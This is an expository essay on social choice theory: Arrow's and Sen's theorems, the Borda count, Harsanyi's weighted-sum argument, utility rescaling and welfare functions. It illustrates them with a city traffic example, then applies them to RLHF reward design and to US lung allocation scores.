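Arrow's theorem requires a rule that can handle every profile. If people's preferences have enough in common, majority rule satisfies the other four conditions. Duncan Black described the best-known case, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that each person likes them less and less as they get further from that person's favourite in either direction. Black proved that, with an odd number of voters, pairwise majorities then always form a consistent order. The top option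 is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites.

In the traffic example, everyone's preferences would be single-peaked along the line fast–bus–quiet if residents ranked the programmes quiet, bus, fast instead of quiet, fast, bus. The median person would then be a bus rider, and bus priority would beat fast traffic by 60 to 40 and quiet streets by 75 to 25.

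With the residents' actual ranking, the three options can't be arranged on a line that makes every group's preferences single-peaked. Someone with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last. But drivers rank quiet last, bus riders rank fast last and residents rank bus last, so none of the three can go in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the same is true of Condorcet's original example.

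Some political theorists hope that discussion can lead people to see the options as lying along a common line. David Miller suggested this in 1992, and Christian List and John Dryzek argued in 2003 that deliberation could help even without making preferences fully single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by List and colleagues as evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect, but an effect that occurs only sometimes is a weak basis for a reward. Drivers and bus riders, who make up three quarters of the city, already fit the line fast–bus–quiet, yet majority preferences still cycle. Discussion also risks producing a common line by persuading people to ignore whatever doesn't fit on it. The approach seems safer when the options differ in only one respect, as with speed limits.

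### Letting the third option count

Maskin keeps the unrestricted domain and relaxes IIA instead. Under his modified condition, the collective order of x and y may also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. He argues that this number gives information about how strongly the person prefers one to the other. Suppose someone prefers x to y, and an observer has no prior reason to expect any option to be better liked than another. The observer would expect a larger gap in utility between x and y if the person ranks a third option between them than if the person ranks it above or below both.

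Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA along with several other conditions. The rule must handle every profile and meet May's conditions for majority rule (equal treatment and positive response), extended to longer lists of options. Its result must not jump abruptly as the profile changes gradually. If separate groups each produce the same strict collective ranking, the top option must also win when the groups are combined. Most familiar rules satisfy all of these conditions except modified IIA. Plurality voting and runoffs fail it because a candidate can lose by splitting the vote with a similar rival.

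The traffic example shows how the inference about strength can go wrong. Drivers and residents rank nothing between fast traffic and bus priority, so each of them adds one point to fast traffic's side. Bus riders rank quiet streets between the two, so each of them adds two points to bus priority's side, and bus priority wins 70 to 65. The bus riders' utility gap between the two options is 10 units, larger than the drivers' gap of 5. But the residents' gap is 12, and the Borda count gives it half the weight of the bus riders' gap. The population-weighted sum puts fast traffic ahead, 7.0 to 5.5.

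The inference is more reasonable for someone who must choose a rule before knowing the options, as the developer of a language model often must. A city choosing among three particular programmes usually has more information.

Maskin's proof treats the population as a continuum. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of voters by requiring that a small change in preferences not have too large an effect. The result also depends on its supporting conditions. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines what other rules are possible, and Maskin credits Gendler with a rule for three options that meets every condition except the one about combining groups.

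There is also more than one way to weaken IIA. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a version called Coherent IIA, which together with five other axioms singles out a different method for deciding when one candidate defeats another. A designer who gives up full IIA therefore still has to decide how much of it to keep, and that decision affects the resulting rule.

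### Doing without a fixed order

A city could also relax the demand for a consistent order. One mild relaxation requires strict preference to be transitive but not ties, so x can tie with y, and y with z, while x beats z. Amartya Sen found a rule that meets this weaker demand and Arrow's other conditions, but he did not expect people to find it attractive. Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get whatever they unanimously want and can each prevent the collective order from ranking any option above one they prefer. If the oligarchy is the entire city, all three traffic programmes tie because citizens are not unanimous about any pair, and the software has no basis for choosing among them.

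If the city accepts the cycle and decides by successive votes, the order of the votes determines the winner:

- If it votes on fast and bus first, fast wins and then loses to quiet.
- If it starts with bus and quiet, bus wins and then loses to fast.
- If it starts with quiet and fast, quiet wins and then loses to bus.

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the programme. A rule might instead return a lottery over the options, which would avoid giving an official that power. But no set of fixed scores for the programmes can represent a cycle, so any of these approaches would require different software, not just a different reward formula.

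### Asking for more than rankings

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Suppose people instead grade each programme as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, for example, and the city ranks the programmes by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this method satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It satisfies IIA because a programme's median depends only on its own grades. If we treat the utilities in the traffic table as grades, the medians are 10 for fast traffic, 5 for bus priority and 4 for quiet streets. Removing quiet streets would not change the other two medians.

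Grading requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their thresholds for each grade can differ widely, the grades may carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a more refined version of median grading, therefore insist on a common language of grades.

Numerical utilities have a similar problem. Sen proved that measuring the gaps between each person's utilities does not escape the impossibility unless we can also compare those gaps between people. Tripling all the drivers' numbers leaves every driver's ranking and relative gaps the same, but it moves fast traffic ahead of quiet streets in the weighted sum, by 15.0 to 8.9. Arrow excluded these comparisons from his framework because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, but in a 2012 interview he acknowledged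 that grading allows forms of voting that his theorem does not cover.

### A resident's own street

Better information does not remove every conflict. In 1970 Sen considered the right to decide certain personal matters for oneself, which most people would accept. He proved that no rule can handle every profile, satisfy the Pareto condition and give even two people the final say over one pair of options each.

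Suppose Ada and Ben live on different side streets. The city can close Ada's street to through traffic, close Ben's, or close neither. Each has the right to decide whether their own street closes when the other stays open.

Ada would prefer to keep both open. If one must close, she would rather it were hers, because she drives along Ben's street to work. Ben most wants Ada's street closed, because his children walk along it to school. His second choice is to close his own, and he likes closing neither least. Assuming that nobody else is affected, every choice is open to an objection:

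- Closing Ada's street overrides Ada, who would rather close neither.
- Closing neither overrides Ben, who would rather close his own.
- Closing Ben's street violates Pareto, because both would rather close Ada's.

The argument requires only that the rule choose an option that respects residents' rights and their unanimous preferences. It does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) or require a complete collective ranking. A reward that adds up utilities always respects unanimous preferences (the Pareto condition), so in some cases it must override someone's decision about their own street.

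The city could protect those decisions by keeping them out of the reward and letting each resident choose. Ada would then leave her street open and Ben would close his, though both would prefer to close Ada's instead. Sen thought the Pareto principle might demand too much here. It counts each resident's wishes about the other's street in the same way as their wishes about their own, and a city could reasonably refuse to do that.

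### The objection that a designer has only one profile

IIA restricts how a rule's results on different profiles can relate to each other, but a city that has finished its survey has only one profile. The economist Ian Little raised this objection in 1952, arguing that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new collective order, with no reason to resemble the old one in any particular way. Paul Samuelson took a similar view.

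In the 1970s, several economists responded with versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile. They replaced IIA with neutrality, which requires the collective order to treat two pairs of options alike if people divide over both in the same way. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives a short proof for two people, which can be applied to one driver and one resident. Both prefer fast to bus, so the collective order ranks fast above bus. They disagree about how quiet compares with each of the other two.

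- If fast comes above quiet, the driver has won a disagreement, and neutrality gives the driver all the others too.
- If quiet comes above fast, the same argument applies to the resident.
- If fast and quiet tie, quiet comes above bus, because fast does. The resident has then won a disagreement, and by neutrality should also have won the one that ended in a tie.

One of the two therefore gets their way on everything. For larger groups, Feldman and Serrano use a stronger condition. If some people get their way on one pair of options, they must also get their way on any other pair where they all prefer the same option, whether or not others join them.

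The traffic table shows this effect if we count each group as one person. Leaving ties aside, there are six possible collective orders. Three match one group's ranking, and the other three break the stronger condition. The Borda order (bus, fast, quiet), for example, ranks bus above fast, as only the bus riders do, but it also ranks fast above quiet, although both the bus riders and the residents prefer quiet to fast.

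Samuelson did not accept neutrality either. He imagined dividing 100 chocolates between two people who both want as many as possible. If one has all 100, many observers would approve of moving one chocolate to the other. But the two would disagree in the same way about moving each further chocolate, however many each already had, so neutrality would require giving them all to the second person.

Feldman and Serrano reply that any procedure that only counts who prefers what, including majority voting, is neutral. That is true, but it does not refute Samuelson's point, because the example is a good reason not to rely on such counts alone.

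A single-profile "dictator" may also be harmless. Kemeny's order for the traffic table happens to match the drivers' ranking, but the rule gives drivers no special status.

The better answer to the objection is that few designers have only one profile. The city will repeat its survey as people move and change their minds, and because of sampling error it does not know even today's profile exactly. The developer of a language model applies one training method to a huge number of questions, and people divide over them in different ways. Both need to know how the rule behaves on profiles other than the one they have.

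### How far the theorems limit AI training

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies these results to RLHF by treating the people who compare a language model's outputs as voters. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align a model through RLHF while treating everyone equally. He concludes from Sen's theorem that a democratic process cannot respect more than one person's private ethical preferences, and that universal alignment through RLHF is therefore impossible. He recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for particular groups or tasks.

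Publishing the rule is good advice even if one rejects the rest of the argument. But the theorems don't fully support Mishra's conclusions. They show that every rule fails for some set of rankings, which may not be the set a developer actually has. They also concern a single choice for everyone, so a model that gives different users different answers can avoid some of these conflicts. This is part of the case for Mishra's narrower models.

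In another respect, Arrow's conditions are too weak. Mishra notes that a rule giving all the power to two people would satisfy the non-dictatorship condition, although hardly anyone would call it democratic.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, emphasise how RLHF differs from an election. Voters typically rank a short, fixed list of candidates to choose a single winner. In RLHF, each judge compares only a few of an unlimited number of possible outputs, the judges may not represent the population, and the result must be a score for outputs nobody has seen. Developers therefore have to generalise from the comparisons they collect as well as combine them. Dai and Fleisig argue that research has concentrated almost entirely on generalising.

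These differences alone do not avoid Arrow's theorem. Dai and Fleisig assume, like Ge and colleagues, that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features. This rules out many combinations of preferences, but with two features, people with different weights can still hold all six possible rankings of any three outputs that do not lie on a straight line. Arrow's argument therefore applies to those three outputs if the developer uses only rankings.

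The differences do affect what the conditions should mean. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity to cover people and outputs that are not in the data. If everyone in the population prefers one output to another by more than a set margin, its reward must be higher by more than that margin.

Restating a condition can change it considerably. The restated majority condition uses the average strength of preference instead of the number of people on each side. In the traffic example, it would require quiet streets (average 8.9) to score above bus priority (average 5.5), even though 75% of people prefer bus priority.

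Dai and Fleisig also consider it naive to think that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input unworkable. They think the conditions a rule should satisfy depend on the decision. Conitzer and colleagues likewise treat the theorem as the start of a field that compares methods and has since expanded from rankings to approvals, grades and judgements about facts. This seems more useful than treating the theorem as settling whether alignment is possible. For example, a city that knows the Borda count violates IIA can take more care over who draws up the list of programmes.

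In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives whose optimal solutions match different classical voting rules, and work out which conditions each one satisfies. Developers who use these objectives have to pick a rule explicitly, and can tell the people affected which conditions it breaks.

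## Comparing strengths of preference and adding them up

Rankings show that drivers and residents disagree about quiet streets, but not that the residents have more at stake. Sen (1999) traces Arrow's impossibility result to this missing information in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins and others persuaded their colleagues that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's had no scientific basis. That left economists with only people's separate rankings, the same information Condorcet and Borda took from votes. Sen thinks votes suit an election but are a poor basis for judging welfare. Arrow's impossibility disappears once a rule may compare people's gains, losses or levels of well-being.

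### What each kind of information allows

Sen showed that measuring the gaps within each person's utilities is not enough. This is because a gap's size can be measured only against another gap. Without comparisons between people, both gaps must come from the same person, which requires at least three options. For example, a driver might say that going from quiet streets to bus priority is as big an improvement as going from bus priority to fast traffic. This comparison involves three options, but IIA lets a rule consider only two at a time, as Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, so the rule cannot use it.

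Suppose we can compare gains and losses between people, but not how well off they are overall. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, leaving ties aside, the only rules that then meet Arrow's conditions are weighted sums of utilities. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

If we can tell who is worse off but not by how much, adding up their utilities makes no sense. A rule that treats everyone alike must then judge each option by the utility at one fixed position, such as the worst-off person or the median. If we also require that the worse off count for at least as much as the better off, the only rule left is maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person does best. The philosopher John Rawls defended a principle of this kind.

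Comparing both gaps and levels of utility allows more rules, but those rules can respond to inequality only crudely. In Roberts's example, a rule that ranks utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good must also rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10), because halving or doubling everyone's distance from 10 leaves every comparison of gaps and levels unchanged. A rule that becomes stricter about inequality as it widens also needs a fixed reference point, such as a utility level that means poverty.

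Knowing whose gap is larger is not enough either. Suppose the city knows only that replacing fast traffic with quiet streets benefits a resident more than it harms a driver, and benefits a bus rider a little. With the utilities in the traffic table, each resident gains 18, each driver loses 10 and each bus rider gains 4, so quiet streets has the higher total utility. If each resident gained 11 and each bus rider gained 1 instead, the order of the gaps would be the same, but fast traffic would win because there are more drivers than residents.

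Still, the comparison does not have to be exact. In Sen's example, we can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without putting everyone's utilities on one precise scale. In the traffic example, quiet streets has the highest total as long as one point of a resident's utility is worth at least 58% as much as one point of anyone else's, so the city does not have to decide whether the figure is 80% or 120%. Between 50% and 58%, fast traffic wins, and below 50%, bus priority wins.

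### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a different argument for adding up, based on how people and societies should judge risks. It has three assumptions:

- Each person judges risky prospects by expected utility, meaning that a prospect is worth the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The collective judgement also follows expected utility.
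- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good collectively. If it is also better for someone, it is collectively better.

Utilities of this kind are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and we can measure them with gambles. If we set a driver's utility at 1 for fast traffic and 0 for quiet streets, bus priority has a utility of 0.5 when the driver would be just as happy with a coin toss between the other two. Harsanyi's conclusion is that the collective value of an outcome must be

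W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is a positive weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Take two people, Ada and Ben, and measure each one's utility from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best). Write W(a, b) for the collective value of an outcome that gives Ada utility a and Ben utility b, with W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1. Compare two coin tosses:

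- On heads, Ada gets a and Ben gets b. On tails, both get 0.
- On heads, Ada gets a and Ben gets 0. On tails, Ada gets 0 and Ben gets b.

Ada has a 50% chance of a either way, and Ben a 50% chance of b. The two tosses are equally good for both of them and so, by the third assumption, equally good collectively. By the second assumption, the value of each toss is the average of its two outcomes, so

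½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b),

which means that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). The collective value splits into a part for Ada and a part for Ben.

It remains to show that each part is proportional to the person's utility. A utility of a means that Ada is indifferent between her outcome and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability a and the worst otherwise. If Ben gets 0 in any case, the collective judgement must also be indifferent, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives

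W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

Ada's weight is thus W(1, 0), the collective value of giving her the best outcome and Ben the worst. The assumptions don't determine that value, so someone still has to judge how good such a result is. The theorem only ensures that this judgement takes the form of a number.

Harsanyi's argument lets a city exclude wasteful outcomes but does not tell it how to choose among the others. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out, every outcome on the Pareto frontier (the outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights. The theorem is still the usual defence of weighted sums in AI, and Wojtowicz and colleagues cite it for that purpose. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) also shows that if the collective judgement violates the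 theorem's third assumption only slightly, it is still close to a weighted sum.

### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better when it contains more total well-being. Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices between risky options and may not measure well-being. John Weymark later formalized the objection.

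Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. A person would then prefer 5 units of well-being for certain (utility 2.24) to a 50% chance of 10 units and a 50% chance of none (average utility 1.58). Harsanyi's sum is also higher when two people get 5 units each (total utility 4.47) than when one gets 10 and the other none (3.16). A utilitarian would rank these two outcomes equally, since the total well-being is the same. Summing the square roots instead gives priority to the worse off, a view called prioritarianism.

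Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but still think the theorem is important because it links the correct attitude to inequality with the correct attitude to risk. If well-being matters in proportion to its amount when one person takes a gamble, it also matters in proportion when we add it up across people. If people should instead be cautious with their own well-being, society should give priority to the worse off.

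Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi more fully. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to a definite quantity. It was clear enough what made one life better than another, but not what made one improvement twice as large as another. On her account, Harsanyi's utilities give the word a definite meaning that it lacked for the older utilitarians, so he cannot have confused them with some independent quantity. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse, in a related proposal, identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept their normative case.

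The dispute may be partly about words, but a city that surveys intensity has to choose a method, and each method relies on an assumption. People's choices between gambles reflect their caution as well as the intensity of their preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several alternatives. One is to ask how many years in a middling state are as good as one year in a good state, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. Another is to ask how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match a large benefit to one person, which assumes that well-being adds up across people, the very thing Harsanyi was trying to prove. Counting the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice gives more weight to more sensitive people.

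### The value of a fair chance

Peter Diamond objected to the theorem's second assumption in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his point with two patients who need the only available kidney equally badly. Most people would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. But if both outcomes have a collective value of 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the kidney to either patient outright, so the calculation gives no weight to the fairness of the toss.

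A common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson attribute to Broome, is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is a different outcome from losing because an official chose someone else, and if unfair treatment harms people, that harm belongs in their utilities. The reply is sensible, but Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone must still work out how to redescribe the outcomes without creating contradictions. Harsanyi instead argued in 1975 that giving moral value to artificial randomisation leads to very counterintuitive policies.

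Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep expected utility for individuals but drop it for society. They require society to strictly prefer a fair coin toss between two options to either option alone when it ranks the two equally but individuals disagree about them. With a few other conditions, this leads to formulas that contain squares or products of people's expected utilities. For two people, one such formula is u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. If two patients need the same kidney, and each has a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 for not getting it, the formula gives 1 when one patient gets it for certain and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 when each has a 50% chance.

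Bradley and Stefánsson look for an answer in people's own attitudes instead. If a 50% chance of getting a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of getting one for certain, a planner who adds up what each prospect is worth to people will prefer to toss a coin for it. They find that the most popular alternatives to expected utility support this only under rather contrived assumptions, and that a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake does better.

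### Choosing a common scale

Choosing the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified is the same problem as choosing a common scale, because doubling a person's weight has the same effect as doubling all of that person's utilities. The table shows the population-weighted sum for the traffic example on four scales.

| Scale | Fast traffic | Bus priority | Quiet streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities as given | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
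| Willingness to pay | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Each person's range set to 0–1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Each person's variance set to 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.22 |

One argument for using people's numbers as given is that their size may be informative. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), two people want the same item, which is worth $100 to one and $50 to the other. Giving it to the first person seems reasonable, but any method that first rescales everyone's numbers will treat the two alike. However, survey answers rarely come in a unit that means the same thing to everyone.

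Money is an imperfect unit of this kind because it is worth more to people who have less of it. The second row assumes that an extra dollar is worth three times as much to a resident as to anyone else. Residents would then pay only a third as much for each point of utility, so quiet streets falls from first place to last even though nobody's utilities have changed.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add that the total depends on which good we use to measure strength of preference. Suppose a change to the traffic signals is worth $30 to a driver who values an hour at $30, and a rival change is worth $20 to a bus rider who values an hour at $10. The driver gains more in dollars, but the bus rider gains more in hours, with two compared to the driver's one.

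The 0–1 scale sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Adding up these scores is called relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an influential set of axioms for it in 1999. Peitler and Schlag have a simpler derivation. Suppose each person has an option that is best for them and worst for everyone else. If neither people's names nor the options' labels matter, all these options must be equally good. On the 0–1 scale, the value of each option is the weight of the person who likes it, so the weights must be equal.

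Peitler and Schlag illustrate the effect of the 0–1 scale with a monopolist who could charge everyone $30, or charge students $20 and adults $35. In dollars, consumers gain more in total from the single price ($82,500 against $71,250). On the 0–1 scale, moving to the single price raises an adult's utility from 0.25 to about 0.33 but lowers a student's from 0.25 to about 0.06, so separate prices give a higher total if there are as many students as adults.

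The 0–1 scale also prevents anyone from taking over the result by reporting enormous numbers, a practical advantage that *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes. But it discards differences in how much people have at stake overall, so a driver who would barely notice the choice of programme gets as much influence as a resident who can't sleep. This is why quiet streets does so badly in the third row of the table.

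Setting everyone's variance to 1 instead takes account of all the options, not just each person's best and worst. In the traffic example it gives the same order as the 0–1 scale. A weakness is that adding duplicate options can change the order, which doesn't happen on the 0–1 scale. If the city listed three almost identical versions of bus priority, the change in variances would put fast traffic ahead, by 0.13 to 0.09.

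### When an option nobody wants changes the winner

A weakness of the 0–1 scale is that one group's rating of a losing option can change which option wins. Suppose the list also includes turning the signals off, which drivers and residents each rate at 0. If bus riders rate it at 0 too, the scores in the table stay the same and bus priority wins. But suppose they rate it at −10, because buses could no longer get through the junctions. Their scale now runs from −10 to 10, so fast traffic, which they rate at 0, moves up to 0.5, while bus priority stays at 1. The total for fast traffic rises from 0.50 to 0.675, overtaking bus priority, which stays at 0.55.

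Nobody has changed their mind about fast traffic or bus priority, so this violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Rescaling divides every gap by the person's full range, which depends on every option in the list. The bus riders' strong dislike of a fourth option widened their range and halved the weight of their preference between the first two.

Arrow noticed in 1951 that dominated options, which everyone considers worse than some other option, could affect the 0–1 scale in this way. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) proposes a measure that sets each person's scale using only options on the Pareto frontier. This would exclude turning the signals off but would not remove the problem entirely. Quiet streets is on the frontier, and if the council withdrew it, rescaling the remaining two programmes would put fast traffic ahead by 0.65 to 0.35.

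Peitler and Schlag think a rule should sometimes violate IIA, and borrow an example from David Pearce. Four of five children would get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, but the second plan would also cure the fifth child of a fatal illness. If a rule considers only these two plans and scales each child's utilities from 0 to 1, the first plan wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to their utilities, and the second plan wins.

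The important choice is therefore which options set the scale. Peitler and Schlag prove that one version of their axioms leads to scaling over the currently available options and another to scaling over every option possible in the setting. Scaling over the available options satisfies their version of IIA, but removing an option can change the order of the rest. Scaling over all possible options avoids that effect, but it uses people's opinions about options that nobody can choose. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner free to pick the reference options could justify nearly any decision. A city that uses the 0–1 scale should therefore fix and publish the reference options before it sees any answers.

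### Sums, products and minimums

Even on an agreed scale, there are other ways to combine utilities than adding them. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, survey many welfare functions, including a family with a single parameter α that controls how strongly the formula favours the worse off:

W = (1/(1 − α)) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

At α = 0, the formula is the ordinary sum. At α = 1, it ranks options in the same order as the Nash product, which multiplies people's utilities together and is named after John Nash's work on bargaining. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin.

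Suppose the software can divide its time among the three programmes, and each group's utility is its average over time on the 0–1 scale. The next table shows the differences, with groups weighted by population.

| α | Time on fast / bus / quiet (%) | Utility of drivers / bus riders / residents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.50 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 37 / 55 / 8 | 0.65 / 0.58 / 0.23 |
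| 1 (Nash product) | 34 / 46 / 20 | 0.57 / 0.54 / 0.34 |
| 2 | 32 / 40 / 27 | 0.52 / 0.51 / 0.40 |
| Without limit (maximin) | 31 / 34 / 35 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.48 |

Switching from the sum to maximin raises the residents' utility from 0 to 0.48 but lowers average utility from 0.55 to 0.48. The maximin result does not depend on how many people are in each group, so residents would get the same share of the time if they were 1% of the population.

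The sum requires people's gains and losses to be comparable, but adding a constant to one person's utilities does not affect its choice. The Nash product needs a meaningful zero point for each person, but not comparable units. Multiplying all the residents' utilities by three triples their factor for every option, so the order of the options stays the same and nobody has to decide what a resident's point is worth compared with a driver's. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into adding a constant, which is why a similar argument singles out each rule. A rule that treats people alike, satisfies IIA and respects the strict form of the Pareto condition must be the sum if everyone's zero point is arbitrary, and the Nash product if everyone's unit is arbitrary.

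The Nash product therefore depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero. Suppose the city decides that residents are fairly well off even under bus priority and adds 0.5 to their utility for every programme. Bus priority still has the highest total utility, but the Nash mixture changes to 27% fast traffic, 73% bus priority and no quiet streets. Nash's bargaining theory sets each person's zero at what they would get if negotiations failed, but a city has no obvious equivalent.

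Maximin needs only comparisons of who is worse off, but it can tie two options even when one is better for some people and worse for nobody. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies IIA and strict Pareto, treats people alike, and favours the worse-off person whenever a choice affects just two people and one of them is worse off whichever option is chosen. If the city had to run one programme all the time, maximin would tie the programmes, since each leaves some group at 0. Leximin would pick bus priority, which leaves the fewest people at 0.

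Under every rule in the family with a finite α, multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number does not change the order, and people whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it. Choosing α is an ethical judgement, and a rather abstract one to put to the public. Chen and Hooker describe an alternative that gives priority to anyone whose utility is within a set distance of the lowest. That distance is a more concrete parameter than α.

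They also tested four of these welfare functions on loan decisions, using a German dataset of 1,000 people in which older applicants were more likely to count as good credit risks. A program predicted each applicant's chance of repaying and then divided a fixed budget. When it maximised the sum of expected utilities, older applicants received a larger share of what they asked for than younger ones. Maximising the Nash product narrowed the difference between age groups but reduced total lending. The experiment was small and the loan amounts were random, so it shows how the functions work more than how a bank would fare.

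### Why a weighted sum settles on one programme

The sum's row is the only one in the table above without a mixture. Changing the weights can at best make a mixture tie with the best single programme, because a mixture's score is an average of the programmes' scores. With weights of about 34% on drivers, 31% on bus riders and 35% on residents, all three programmes score 0.48, and so does every way of dividing time among them. This reward would not favour the maximin mixture over running one programme all year, and the slightest change in the weights would make a single programme strictly best.

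The same thing happens in larger systems. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a language model by how its choices affect people's welfare. Under their assumptions, the achievable effects form a shape with flat sides and corners, and a weighted sum of those effects always reaches its maximum at a corner. Each corner corresponds to a model that gives the same answer every time it gets the same question. On each question, the model with the highest sum picks the option that the weighted average of people's preferences favours, however narrow the margin.

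This assumes that people value a mixture at the average of its parts. If the first quiet night of the week is worth much more to residents than the seventh, their utility for a mixture is higher than the average, and even a plain sum may favour sharing. But the city would have to measure that effect and include it in the reward. Otherwise, it needs a nonlinear welfare function or a separate constraint, such as a minimum for each group, to get a mixture.

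### Averages over time

With a nonlinear welfare function, it matters whether one averages before or after applying the function. The order makes no difference with a sum. Suppose the city judges policies by the worst-off group and wants to divide time between programmes 31/34/35, as in the table. It could alternate programmes from day to day, or hold a lottery on 1 January with those odds and run the winning programme all year.

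| What the city applies maximin to | Lottery once a year | Daily alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's utilities, averaged afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Each group's average for the year as it turns out | 0 | 0.48 |
| Each group's expected utility before the lottery | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Some group gets nothing on any single day, so a reward based on each day's worst-off group is always 0 and the software can't learn from it. If the reward is instead based on the worst-off group's average over the year, alternating between groups scores higher than the lottery. If it is based on each group's expected result before the lottery is drawn, the two score the same, even though the lottery will leave one group with nothing all year. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the average welfare of the results "expected scalarised returns" and the welfare of the average results "scalarised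 expected returns".

The distinction is closely related to Diamond's objection. Bradley and Stefánsson call a theory thoroughly ex post if it values each outcome without regard to its chances and only then combines the values. Such a theory cannot count a lottery's fairness in its favor. Judging by expected utilities does allow for that, but it can treat a fair chance as just as good as a fair result. With traffic signals, the city can give people turns, so it seems better to judge the year by its actual results. When two patients need the same kidney, they cannot take turns, and equal treatment can offer them at most a fair chance.

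Averaging over the year also makes the software harder to train. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, but the welfare of the year's totals is not the sum of each day's welfare, so the best action depends on what each group has already received. With the same cars in the same queues, the software should switch to fast traffic after ten days of quiet streets, because the drivers have received nothing, but to bus priority after ten days of fast traffic. It therefore has to keep a running total for each group and take those totals into account when it chooses an action. Chen and Hooker cite Weng (2019) and Siddique and colleagues (2020), who replaced the usual reward objective with a welfare function of the distribution of rewards.

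The city must also choose what period to average over. If the software ran quiet streets for the first 128 days of the year and not again that year, the residents' yearly average would be the same as with daily alternation. A weekly average would rule that out, but would also stop the software from saving quiet nights for the summer, when people sleep with their windows open.

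## Setting weights by public exercise: organ allocation in the United States

A public body needs a source for its weights, whichever welfare function it prefers. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, has tried to set them partly by asking people. Its score for lungs has been in use since March 2023, so there is evidence of how the chosen weights affected patients.

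### From 36 classes to one score

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them, and the lungs go to the first patient whose doctors accept the offer. Until 2023 the computer ranked patients by class. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes 36 classes for lungs from adult donors, based on distance from the donor hospital, age and blood type. Medical need, scored from 0 to 100, mattered only within a class. A patient with a score of 50 at a hospital 200 nautical miles away came before a patient with a score of 90 at 251 miles, because the innermost zone ended at 250.

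A composite score removes such boundaries. It is the weighted sum of a patient's ratings on each criterion, which usually run from 0 to 1. The patient with the highest total comes first.

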